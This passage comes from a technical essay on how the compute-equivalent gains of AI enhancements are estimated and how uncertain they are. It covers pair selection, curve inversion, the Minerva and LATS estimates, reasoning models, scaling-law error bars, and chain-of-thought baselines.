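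- The 7.5% appears only as a point on a chart. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several copies only for the table that contains the 6.7%, so the 7.5% presumably comes from a single model. One of the other averages in that table has an interval from 7.2% to 8.5%, and a single model's score would vary more.
- Li and colleagues used the validation problems to tune some of AlphaCode's settings. They say that overfitting explains some of the difference between validation and test scores. The 9-billion-parameter model, for instance, solved 16.9% of the validation problems and 14.3% of the test problems.

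Davidson and colleagues call the win robust because it also occurs with ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million candidate programs. This makes it less likely that the smaller model won because of one lucky batch of programs. But all four comparisons use the same 117 problems, so they don't show whether the win would hold on other problems.

At most, the scores support a near tie and a rough estimate of 6, because the difference between them is too uncertain to support "more than 6". With the six techniques in place, the score rises by about 6 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the 1-billion one. If the plain models improve at a similar rate, an error of 2 points in the difference changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 2 in either direction.

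### Keeping the highest pair

One paper often contains several pairs that satisfy the rule. Davidson and colleagues keep the pair with the highest ratio for each benchmark, unless they have a specific reason to reject it. This would be the right choice if every score were exact and the gain were the same at every scale, because all the bounds would then be true and the highest would be the most informative. For example, a bound of "more than 26" narrows the range further than "more than 2".

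When scores are noisy, however, the highest ratio is also the most likely to come from a false win. An enhanced model that is truly worse than a larger baseline by one standard error of the difference between their scores will still appear to win about 16% of the time. If a paper contains four such comparisons with independent errors, the chance of at least one false win is about 50%. Comparisons within one paper usually share questions and models, so their errors are partly correlated and the chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of pairs.

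Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. When an enhanced model wrongly appears to lose, the pair drops out and another true bound, usually a lower one, takes its place. When it wrongly appears to beat a much larger baseline, the false bound replaces all the true ones. Testing more model sizes should improve an estimate, but with this rule it creates more chances for a false bound.

Choosing the pair with the highest bound also selects the scale at which a technique works best. On LAMBADA, the rule would keep a bound of at least 65 for few-shot prompting and drop the result at 1.3 billion parameters, where the examples made performance worse. Readers who see only that bound would expect the technique to help models of every size.

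Davidson and colleagues give four reasons for departing from the highest ratio:

1. If a paper has several baselines, they use the best one. This lowers the estimate, and they applied it to a later method of training verifiers.
2. If a model combines several techniques and they want the gain from one, they discard the pair. They did this for WebGPT and for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
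3. If a paper tests several sizes of fine-tuning dataset, they use the largest, because they are more interested in capable models.
4. If several test settings give the same gain, they pick one arbitrarily, as they did with AlphaCode's number of candidate programs.

The first two make the estimates more conservative. The third can raise them, since verification only helped once the training set was large enough. Davidson and colleagues also didn't apply the first consistently. On PIQA, they used a one-shot baseline although the zero-shot baseline was better, and using the zero-shot baseline would have removed the gain.

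None of the four accounts for chance. A simple fix would be to count a win only if its margin is at least twice the standard error of the difference. This rule would eliminate AlphaCode's bound of 6. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of problems with all six techniques and 6.7% without them. That difference might meet the threshold if the plain model solved almost nothing that the enhanced one missed, but the bound would be 1 because the two models had the same pre-training compute.

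## Point estimates from a fitted scaling curve

When a family's models are far apart in size, pairwise comparisons give only a wide range for the compute-equivalent gain, but a fitted curve gives a single estimate. It does so even when the enhanced model outscores every trained baseline.

### Inverting the curve

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues describe the procedure. One fits a curve f to the baseline scores and uses it as the scaling curve in the definition of the gain, where q is the enhanced model's score and C its training compute:

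CEG = f⁻¹(q) / C

They recommend this only when a paper tests the baseline at three or more scales and a simple curve fits the scores well. Their usual choice is a log-linear fit, a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of training compute:

f(C) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here b is the number of points that the baseline gains from ten times the compute. Setting f(C′) equal to q gives log₁₀ C′ = (q − a)/b. Subtracting log₁₀ C from both sides gives the logarithm of the gain:

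log₁₀ CEG = (q − f(C)) / b

The compute-equivalent gain is 10 raised to the ratio of the technique's benefit to the benefit of tenfold compute, both measured in points. In the invented example from the first section, the technique adds 14 points and tenfold compute adds 20, so the gain is 10^(14/20), or about 5.

The formula measures the technique's benefit relative to the fitted curve rather than the baseline model's actual score. If the baseline model scores above the curve, the formula also attributes that surplus to the technique.

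With only two baselines, the line passes through both scores and the formula becomes simpler. Suppose the larger baseline took R times as much compute as the smaller one, their scores are s₁ and s₂, and the enhanced model has the smaller one's compute. Then:

CEG = R^((q − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁))

The exponent is the technique's improvement divided by the improvement from scaling. If it is below 1, the enhanced score lies between the two baselines and the gain must be between 1 and R. If it is above 1, the enhanced model outperforms the larger baseline, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the line beyond the last measured score.

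A curve must also keep rising to be inverted. In one of the survey's two-point fits, the larger baseline scored lower than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless. Pooling models from several families to get more points can cause the same problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the accuracy of pretrained models often doesn't rise steadily with compute across families. The best scores that developers reach after further training rise much more consistently.

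### Process-based verification

The survey's estimate for process-based verification is an interpolation between two baselines. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) builds on the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, which are trained with outcome supervision. Under outcome supervision, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Process supervision instead trains the verifier on a label for each step, up to the first mistake.

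Lightman and colleagues tested outcome supervision and process supervision on 500 school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They used large models based on GPT-4 and small models with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues put the outcome-supervised score at 52% for the small model and 72% for the large one. Process supervision added about 8 points to the small model's score. Since 200 times the compute adds 20 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

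The pairs alone establish only that the gain is between 1 and 200, because the small model with process supervision beat its own baseline but lost to the large model. Within that range, the exact shape of the curve makes little difference to the estimate. A logistic curve, an S-shape running from 0 to 100%, gives about 7 instead of 8 when drawn through the same two scores. Errors in the compute ratio also have a reduced effect, because the ratio is raised to the power of only 0.4. If the large model had used 400 times the compute instead of 200, the estimate would rise from 8 to 11.

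The slope is less certain than the arithmetic because the two baselines differ in more than compute. The large verifier learned from automatic checks of final answers. For the small one, Lightman and colleagues also tried using the large process-supervised verifier to label each solution as correct or incorrect, and this worked noticeably better than checking answers. Davidson and colleagues say they used the best outcome-supervised baseline, so the small model had better training labels than the large one. With the same kind of labels at both scales, the baseline would probably improve by more than 20 points, and an 8-point benefit would convert to a smaller gain.

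The estimate of 8 for process supervision describes a small model trained on labels from a large verifier with 200 times its compute. Humans labeled the steps for the large verifier but not for the small-scale experiment, although the survey describes process supervision as having humans check each step.

At the larger scale, where the labels came from humans, process supervision solved 78% of the problems and outcome supervision 72%. With the same slope, the 6-point difference corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 5. But Lightman and colleagues warn that the two training sets aren't directly comparable, because the process-supervised set was about ten times smaller and consisted mostly of solutions with wrong answers.

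### The LATS agent on HotpotQA

The same formula gives a far larger number for LATS, the agent program that helped GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. At each step, the model proposes five possible next actions, such as a search. The program rates them, partly using a score from the model, and continues from the most promising. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and tries again, up to 50 times.

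With GPT-3.5, LATS answered 71% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, answered 32%. To convert the 39-point difference into compute, Davidson and colleagues needed to know how much a larger model improves the score, but Zhou and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA. Davidson and colleagues therefore used a result from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by about 15 points. Assuming that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400.

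The 15 points come from prompts that simply ask for the answer, whereas the 39 points start from ReAct. Chen and colleagues tested both models with three prompting methods, and each gives a different slope:

| Prompting method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference | Gain for LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.4% | 37.2% | 14.8 | about 430 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% | 45.0% | 17.0 | about 200 |
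| ReAct | 31.4% | 42.0% | 10.6 | about 4,800 |

ReAct's slope is the one that matches the baseline, and using it gives an estimate of 4,800, twelve times the published one. But adopting 4,800 wouldn't be an improvement, because it depends on extending a line from 42% to 71% with no scores in between.

The two papers also report different baselines. When GPT-3.5 answered directly, it scored 22.4% in Chen and colleagues' test and 32% in Zhou and colleagues' test. With ReAct, it scored almost the same in both, 31.4% and 32%. Chen and colleagues used 500 questions and a Google search tool, while Zhou and colleagues used 100 questions and a Wikipedia tool. The published slope relies on the direct-answer scores, where the two sets of results agree least.

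Extrapolation also magnifies errors in compute estimates. If GPT-4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, as the survey's estimate for Orca implies, a pairwise bound would rise from 10 to 25, but the fitted estimate would rise from 400 to about 4,300, because the exponent of 2.6 applies to the error too.

The estimate also depends on which LATS variant is used. The version that scored 71% first tries to answer by reasoning from memory and searches only if that fails. The version that uses ReAct throughout scored 63%, which would give a gain of about 120 with the published slope. In both versions, the test environment reports whether the agent's answer is correct, and the search stops once it is. More training wouldn't give a baseline model that information. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate very uncertain because the line has only two points.

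### Minerva and the three PaLM models

Minerva meets the survey's condition of three baseline scales. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022) made it by further training Google's three PaLM models on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, with the formulas left intact. They also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions for each MATH problem and 16 for each question in MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics. The other two benchmarks were GSM8K and OCWCourses, a set of 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses.

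The table sets the survey's fitted estimates beside the scores and the bounds for fine-tuning alone:

| | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM | OCWCourses | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.1% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| PaLM 62B | 33.0% | 39.1% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 58.7% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Minerva 8B | 16.2% | 35.6% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 28.4% | 43.4% | 12.5% | 25.4% |
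| Minerva 62B | 52.4% | 53.9% | 12.9% | 27.6% |
| Bound from pairs | less than 9 | less than 9 | more than 67 | more than 67 |
| Fitted gain, fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 67 | 1,700 |
| Fitted gain, with voting | 6 | 12 | 2,400 | 1,200,000 |

Fine-tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8K. But a tenfold increase in compute raises PaLM's score by only about 4 points on MATH, compared with about 29 on GSM8K. A straight line fitted to PaLM's scores, using the compute figures listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), therefore gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1,600 on MATH, close to the published figure, and only 2.4 on GSM8K.

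For GSM8K, the fitted line gives the smaller model a gain of 2.4 without voting and 6.4 with it, and the 62-billion-parameter model 5.7 and about 21. The published gain of 5 without voting is closer to the larger model's estimate, while the published 6 with voting matches the smaller model's. Voting therefore appears to add almost nothing when the published figures are compared, although it raises the estimated gain substantially for each model.

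The modest estimates all come from scores within PaLM's range. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, some PaLM model did better than the enhanced model, so the line only interpolates between measured scores. On MATH, Minerva 8B's 14.1% is well above PaLM's best score of 8.8%, and voting raises it to 25.4%. PaLM would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to reach 25.4% along the line, roughly 18,000 times the compute of its largest model. Comparing pairs of models shows only that the gain is more than 67, with or without voting, because there is no larger PaLM model to compare against.

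On OCWCourses, Minerva 8B's score is at the edge of the range, 0.6 points above that of the largest PaLM. That difference is less than two problems, and the fitted gain of 67 is the same as the lower bound. Voting raises the score by another 4.8 points and multiplies the estimate by 36.

A different curve gives very different answers outside PaLM's range. Fitting a logistic curve to the same PaLM scores, by drawing a straight line through their log-odds, gives these gains:

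| | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-STEM, Minerva 8B | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K, Minerva 62B | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| OCWCourses, Minerva 8B | 71 | 50 |
| OCWCourses, Minerva 8B with voting | 2,700 | 200 |
| MATH, Minerva 8B | 1,600 | 200 |
| MATH, Minerva 8B with voting | 1,100,000 | 1,000 |

On MATH, both curves pass within 0.6 points of all three PaLM scores, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The logistic curve gives a lower gain because it steepens as it leaves the bottom of the scale, where PaLM's scores lie. It is also unreliable, since its estimate of 50 for OCWCourses without voting is below the pairwise bound of 67. This happens because the curve overestimates the largest PaLM's score.

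Whether fine-tuning appears to help large models more also depends on which curve is fitted. On MATH, the estimated gains for the three sizes of Minerva, from smallest to largest, are about 1,600, 500,000 and 1.8 million with the straight line, and about 200, 170 and 40 with the logistic curve. The largest Minerva was also fine-tuned on far fewer tokens than the smallest (26 billion against 164 billion), so neither set of estimates isolates the effect of scale.

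Davidson and colleagues find some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear model doesn't capture how performance scales. They note that benchmark scores often level off or fall as models grow, and that reliable estimates would require a precise description of how scores change with model size.

### Reasoning models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used a fitted curve to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way and did far better on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor.

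Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT series. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match each reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the ordinary model they took as its base to get the gain. They estimate that the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than their bases, so leaving out the extra compute inflates the estimated gain only slightly.

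The gain for o1 over GPT-4o is about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and with other reasoning models. The gains across the OpenAI and Anthropic models range from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

A sigmoid suits benchmark scores better than a straight line because it can't exceed the maximum score. But it flattens near the top, so small errors in a high score, or in the assumed maximum, can change the estimated gain a lot. For example, on a logistic curve that ends at 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes nearly twice as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 60%.

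The fit also assumes that the GPT models differ only in compute. Some of the later models' improvement came from better training methods, so attributing all of it to compute makes the curve too steep. A given improvement in score then converts to too little compute. Ho and Berg warn that their method may therefore underestimate the gain from reasoning. They add that some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data.

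#### Guessed pairs

Estimating a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning training requires comparing the same model with and without it, but the developers haven't said which base models they used. Ho and Berg paired GPT-4o with o1-preview, with o1 at two levels of reasoning effort, and with the later o3. They consider the o3 pair the most speculative, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. If so, the estimate also includes the effect of whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o.

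The estimate for Anthropic's models depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The evidence for this is that Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its "extended thinking" mode turned off, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade could include changes other than reasoning training, and the estimate would count those as well.

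#### Longer thinking at the time of use

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg could separate this effect from that of training. They divided the gain with thinking on by the gain with it off, and found that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. Because gains multiply, splitting a total gain of 10 equally gives a factor of about 3 from each, not 5.

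Some of the share credited to training may come from longer answers, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning thinking on multiplies the output by a further 10 to 20. A gain equivalent to 10 times the training compute can therefore come with 20 to 60 times as much output per question.

The philosopher Toby Ord cites this split when discussing what reasoning training is for. People often treat it as a cheap way to train a smarter model, since reasoning models beat their base models even with thinking turned off. Ord has mainly seen it as a way to make productive use of more computation per question, which is costly every time someone uses the model. On Ho and Berg's figures, about half of the gain comes from the smarter model and about half from the extra computation per question.

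The total also depends on the token budget the model is given for reasoning. Versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger budgets tended to have larger gains. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that larger token budgets can improve scores substantially, but that the improvement varies widely between benchmarks. A reasoning model's gain therefore applies to one budget on one benchmark. With a 64,000-token budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times higher on a mock mathematics competition than on GPQA Diamond.

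#### Families without enough data

Ho and Berg couldn't extend the method to most other developers. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few data points to fit a good curve. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models.

More scores would not have been enough to estimate the gain for DeepSeek, because its ordinary model, V3, had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model, R1. Using V3 as the baseline would therefore understate the gain, since V3 already included some of the technique. R1 also had other fine-tuning that might not count as reasoning training.

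To see how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg compared average scores across the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, which requires neither a curve nor compute figures. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. They barely improved on tasks such as guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. The compute-equivalent gain is about 1 where scores don't change. The central estimate of 10 comes from mathematics and science tests on which reasoning models do especially well.

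## How uncertain a curve through two or three points is

The estimated gain of 400 for the LATS agent on HotpotQA depends on a line through two baseline scores. A line can fit any two scores exactly, even if they are nearly random. Statisticians usually estimate a curve's error from its residuals, the gaps between the curve and the measured scores. With only two scores, the residuals are always zero, so they can't be used to estimate the line's error.

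### How an error in the slope grows

The exponent in the log-linear formula is divided by the slope (the number of points that tenfold compute adds), so a small error in the slope can change the gain a lot. The estimate for LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the slope were 12 instead of 15, the gain would be about 1,800, and if it were 18, about 150.

An error of 3 points is quite likely. The slope comes from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 questions, and if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Changing that difference by two standard errors gives a slope of 9.3 and a gain of about 16,000 at the low end, or a slope of 20.7 and a gain of about 80 at the high end.

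The 39 points are uncertain too, because they come from only 100 questions and have a standard error of about 6.5. For an improvement Δ and a slope b, with standard errors σ_Δ and σ_b, the relative error in the logarithm of the gain is roughly

√[(σ_Δ/Δ)² + (σ_b/b)²]

For LATS, the standard error is about 25% of the logarithm of the gain. The base-10 logarithm is 2.6, so its standard error is about 0.66, which is a factor of 4.5 in the gain. The range within one standard error runs from about 90 to 1,800. Some of the noise probably cancels, but the calculation also leaves out the uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute.

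The same relative error in the slope changes larger gains by a larger factor. If the true slope is 10% lower than the fitted one, a gain of 8 becomes 10, a gain of 400 becomes 780, and the 1.2 million published for Minerva with voting becomes 5.7 million. Davidson and colleagues also used two-point lines for their second set of estimates for step-by-step prompting, but seven of the eight gains in that set are between 1.2 and 2. Even if the true slope were 30% lower, a gain of 2 would only rise to 2.7.

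### Three points and one degree of freedom

A straight line has two unknowns, its height and its slope. Each score beyond the second adds one degree of freedom, an independent piece of information about how much the scores scatter. The survey's rule for fitting a curve requires at least three baseline scales, and three scales leave one degree of freedom.

The three PaLM models scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% on MATH, and Lewkowycz and colleagues list their sizes as 8.63, 62.50 and 540.35 billion parameters. A straight line through these scores has a slope of 4.07 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.99 and a standard error of 0.38 on the slope. Three points leave only one degree of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the slope, from −0.8 to 8.9. This interval includes zero, so the fit alone doesn't establish that PaLM's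 score rises with compute. With plenty of data, the multiplier would be about 2 and the same standard error would give an interval from 3.3 to 4.8.

The multiplier is so large because the estimate of scatter depends only on how far the middle score lies from a line between the outer two. Very noisy scores can still line up by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimated scatter is less than a tenth of the true scatter about 8% of the time.

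The same calculation for all four of Minerva's benchmarks gives these slopes for PaLM:

| Benchmark | R² | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.99 | 4.1 | −0.8 to 8.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.99 | 29.1 | −2.1 to 60.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | 0.9998 | 20.4 | 16.6 to 24.2 |
| OCWCourses | 0.89 | 3.1 | −10.9 to 17.1 |

With three points, an R² of 0.99 isn't enough to rule out a flat line. Only MMLU-STEM has a clearly positive slope by this test, and its nearly perfect fit could be partly luck.

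### Inverse prediction

Estimating a compute-equivalent gain requires inverse prediction, which estimates the compute that would produce an observed score, the reverse of the usual prediction of a score from compute. The estimate divides by an uncertain slope, so we can use Edgar Fieller's method for putting a confidence interval on a ratio of two uncertain quantities.

Let x be the logarithm of compute and q the enhanced model's score. The interval contains every x at which the true baseline line could plausibly pass through q:

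|q − ȳ − b(x − x̄)| ≤ t × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the baselines' log compute and scores, b is the slope, s is the estimated scatter, n is the number of baselines, S is the sum of the squared distances of their log compute from x̄, and t is the multiplier.

The left side is the distance between q and the fitted line, and the right side is the margin of error. At large x, the distance grows by b for each unit of x, while the margin grows by t times the slope's standard error. If the margin grows faster, every sufficiently large x satisfies the inequality, and the interval has no upper end. This happens exactly when the confidence interval for the slope includes zero. The baseline might then be flat and never reach q, so we can't put an upper limit on the compute it would need.

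On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 14.1% without voting. PaLM's exact sizes give a gain of about 1,400, slightly less than the 1,600 from rounded sizes. Fieller's method gives these intervals:

| Confidence level | Gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 870 to 2,400 |
| 80% | 400 to 12,000 |
| 90% | 170 to 3 million |
| 95% | more than 59, no upper end |

(Formally, the 95% set also includes gains below one ten-billionth, from lines that slope downward. Assuming that scores rise with compute removes them.)

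A comparison with the largest PaLM model, using the exact sizes and no curve, already shows that the gain is more than 63, so the fitted line doesn't improve on the pairwise bound at the 95% level. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats Minerva's score as exact. Giving that score the same scatter as PaLM's lowers the bottom of the interval to about 21.

The method gives a better result on MMLU-STEM, where the same Minerva model has an estimated gain of 4.7, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 6.5. The slope there is well determined by this test, and the enhanced score lies between two PaLM scores.

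### Borrowing information from elsewhere

PaLM's GSM8K score rises from 4% to 57%, and nobody doubts that the model improves with scale. One can fairly object that a statistical test that can't rule out a flat line leaves out what researchers know from other models and benchmarks. Using that knowledge can narrow the interval a lot, but it requires further assumptions.

One way to estimate the scatter without using the residuals is from the number of test questions. OCWCourses has 272 problems, which implies standard errors of roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points for PaLM's scores. If the limited number of questions is the only source of scatter, the multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 12.7 to 1.96, and the slope's interval shrinks from between −10.9 and 17.1 to between 1.2 and 5.0. This assumes that the true curve is exactly straight and that retraining the same model would give the same score.

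Another option is to take the slope from other model families. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected data on 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws for loss. They tried fixing the effect of model size at values from an earlier study and fitting only the rest of the law to the new family. For the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from partly trained versions of 1-billion-parameter models. But for Meta's OPT-175B, the predictions were wrong by 37%, 25% and 15%, depending on which smaller model they used.

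Even the smallest of those errors causes a large error in the compute-equivalent gain, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the exponent of 0.05 from the early fit in the first section, a 15% error in loss corresponds to a factor of about 16 in compute.

Benchmark slopes are harder to take from other tests or models. PaLM's slope on GSM8K is seven times its slope on MATH, although both are mathematics tests and the models are the same. On MATH, the scores of the three Minerva models rise by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, although each started as a PaLM model. Using that slope for PaLM would give a gain of about 15, which the pairwise bound rules out. Even if good outside evidence put PaLM's slope on MATH between 3.5 and 4.5 points, the gain could still be anywhere from about 700 to 4,600.

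### The shape of the curve

All these intervals assume that the baseline follows a straight line. On MATH, a power law, which makes the score proportional to compute raised to a fixed power, lowers the smallest Minerva model's gain even more than the logistic curve does:

| Curve | Largest miss (points) | Gain without voting | Gain with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.4 | 1,400 | 830,000 |
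| Logistic curve | 0.6 | 180 | 910 |
| Power law | 0.7 | 160 | 630 |

The straight line fits slightly better than the others, but a 0.3-point difference in the largest error is too small to justify choosing between 630 and 830,000.

Fieller's interval doesn't account for this. With voting, the 95% interval for the straight line starts at about 1,300, so it excludes the estimates from both other curves. A more flexible curve wouldn't help, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can usually pass exactly through three points, again leaving no residuals. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) lists many forms that researchers have used for scaling laws, some with up to seven parameters.

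With more data, one can choose a curve's shape by fitting candidates to smaller models and checking their predictions for larger ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues did this for benchmark scores in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They counted an extrapolation as reliable if its average relative error was below 10%. A simple power law met this standard with the least compute in the fitted data, closely followed by a power law whose slope can change. Two-stage methods, which predict loss first and then convert it to a score with a linear or logistic curve, needed much more.

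Some benchmarks don't follow any of these shapes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend. The study measured model improvement by loss rather than compute, which usually makes the relationship with scores more regular.

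The pattern can also change with the details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. So a slope or curve shape from one paper may not apply to the same benchmark in another.

### What happens with hundreds of training runs

The best-known scaling law shows that having far more data doesn't guarantee a correct error estimate. The Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted loss to a formula with five parameters:

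L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. The constants determine an exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. The researchers reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the original Chinchilla paper's losses from a chart because they weren't published as a table. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's color. After excluding five outliers, they had 240 models. To measure uncertainty, they refitted the formula to 4,000 random resamples of the data. Their estimate of the exponent was 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the one in the original paper. They calculated that an interval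 as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The Chinchilla researchers' fitting program averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them, which made the value being minimized so small that the program stopped too early. It stopped early on the resampled data too, so every refit ended close to where it started and the results looked far more certain than they were. Rounding in the published formula made the fit worse still, since changing β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

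*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered 115 points from another chart in the Chinchilla paper and found an interval about 0.045 wide. Both checks were consistent with the Chinchilla paper's main conclusion that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The corrected fit agrees better with that paper's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70. But for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

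Extrapolation remains hard even when the fitting program works properly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the forecast's distance from the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the forecasts of equally good curves can differ. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the smallest fitting error that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that can't contain a good fit. It can therefore find the full range of forecasts from near-optimal curves.

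Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that fitted synthetic data with errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard method hadn't found the best fit. The straight-line estimate for Minerva with voting extrapolates much further, to more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM model, from only three scores.

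### How many baseline models are enough

The studies of loss give no single minimum number of models for fitting a curve. Choshen and colleagues fitted scaling laws only to families with at least three models, and even good fits typically had errors of about 4%. Retraining the same design from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%, so a single run at each size can mislead. Choshen and colleagues also found that several small models are sometimes more useful than one large one. Including losses from partway through training made their fits much more accurate, but papers that introduce post-training enhancements rarely report scores for partly trained baselines.

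Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend training models at a few widely spaced sizes rather than many close together. They used two sizes to fit a curve and a third to check it. The three PaLM models resemble this design, but *Small-Scale Experiments* trained between 128 and 512 models at each size to find good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In a related test, no scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 settings per size, and the fit was accurate only with 256. Even with 128 runs at each of four sizes, independent fits agreed near the data but diverged when extended far beyond it.

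For benchmark scores, a fourth baseline model would help considerably. The number by which the standard error is multiplied to get a 95% interval falls from 12.7 with three models to 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.4 with eight, the number of sizes in the GPT-3 family. If a fourth PaLM model had left the slope on MATH and its standard error unchanged, the interval for the slope would have been 2.4 to 5.7, and the gain would have had an upper limit. That limit would still depend on the assumption of a straight line, and checking it would require a baseline model that scores about as well as Minerva.

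## Biases from weak baselines, mismatched models and selective reporting

Small test sets and short curves cause random errors, so repeating a test with new questions might give a higher or lower estimate of the gain. A systematic error, or bias, pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. For example, if developers trained the larger baseline badly, an enhanced model will beat it too easily however many questions the test contains.

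Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, is a useful case for studying bias. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain from two sets of published results, and the two estimates differed widely.

### Two estimates for one technique

The higher estimate comes from Google's PaLM models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) usually put eight solved examples before each question. The examples gave only the answers in the baseline condition, called standard prompting, and added the reasoning in the enhanced condition. With reasoning, the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it on several tests, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible. Each of these results gives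 a gain of more than 9. In letter concatenation, where the model joins the last letters of the words in a name ("Lady Gaga" becomes "ya"), even the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning beat the largest model without it, which gives a gain of more than 67.

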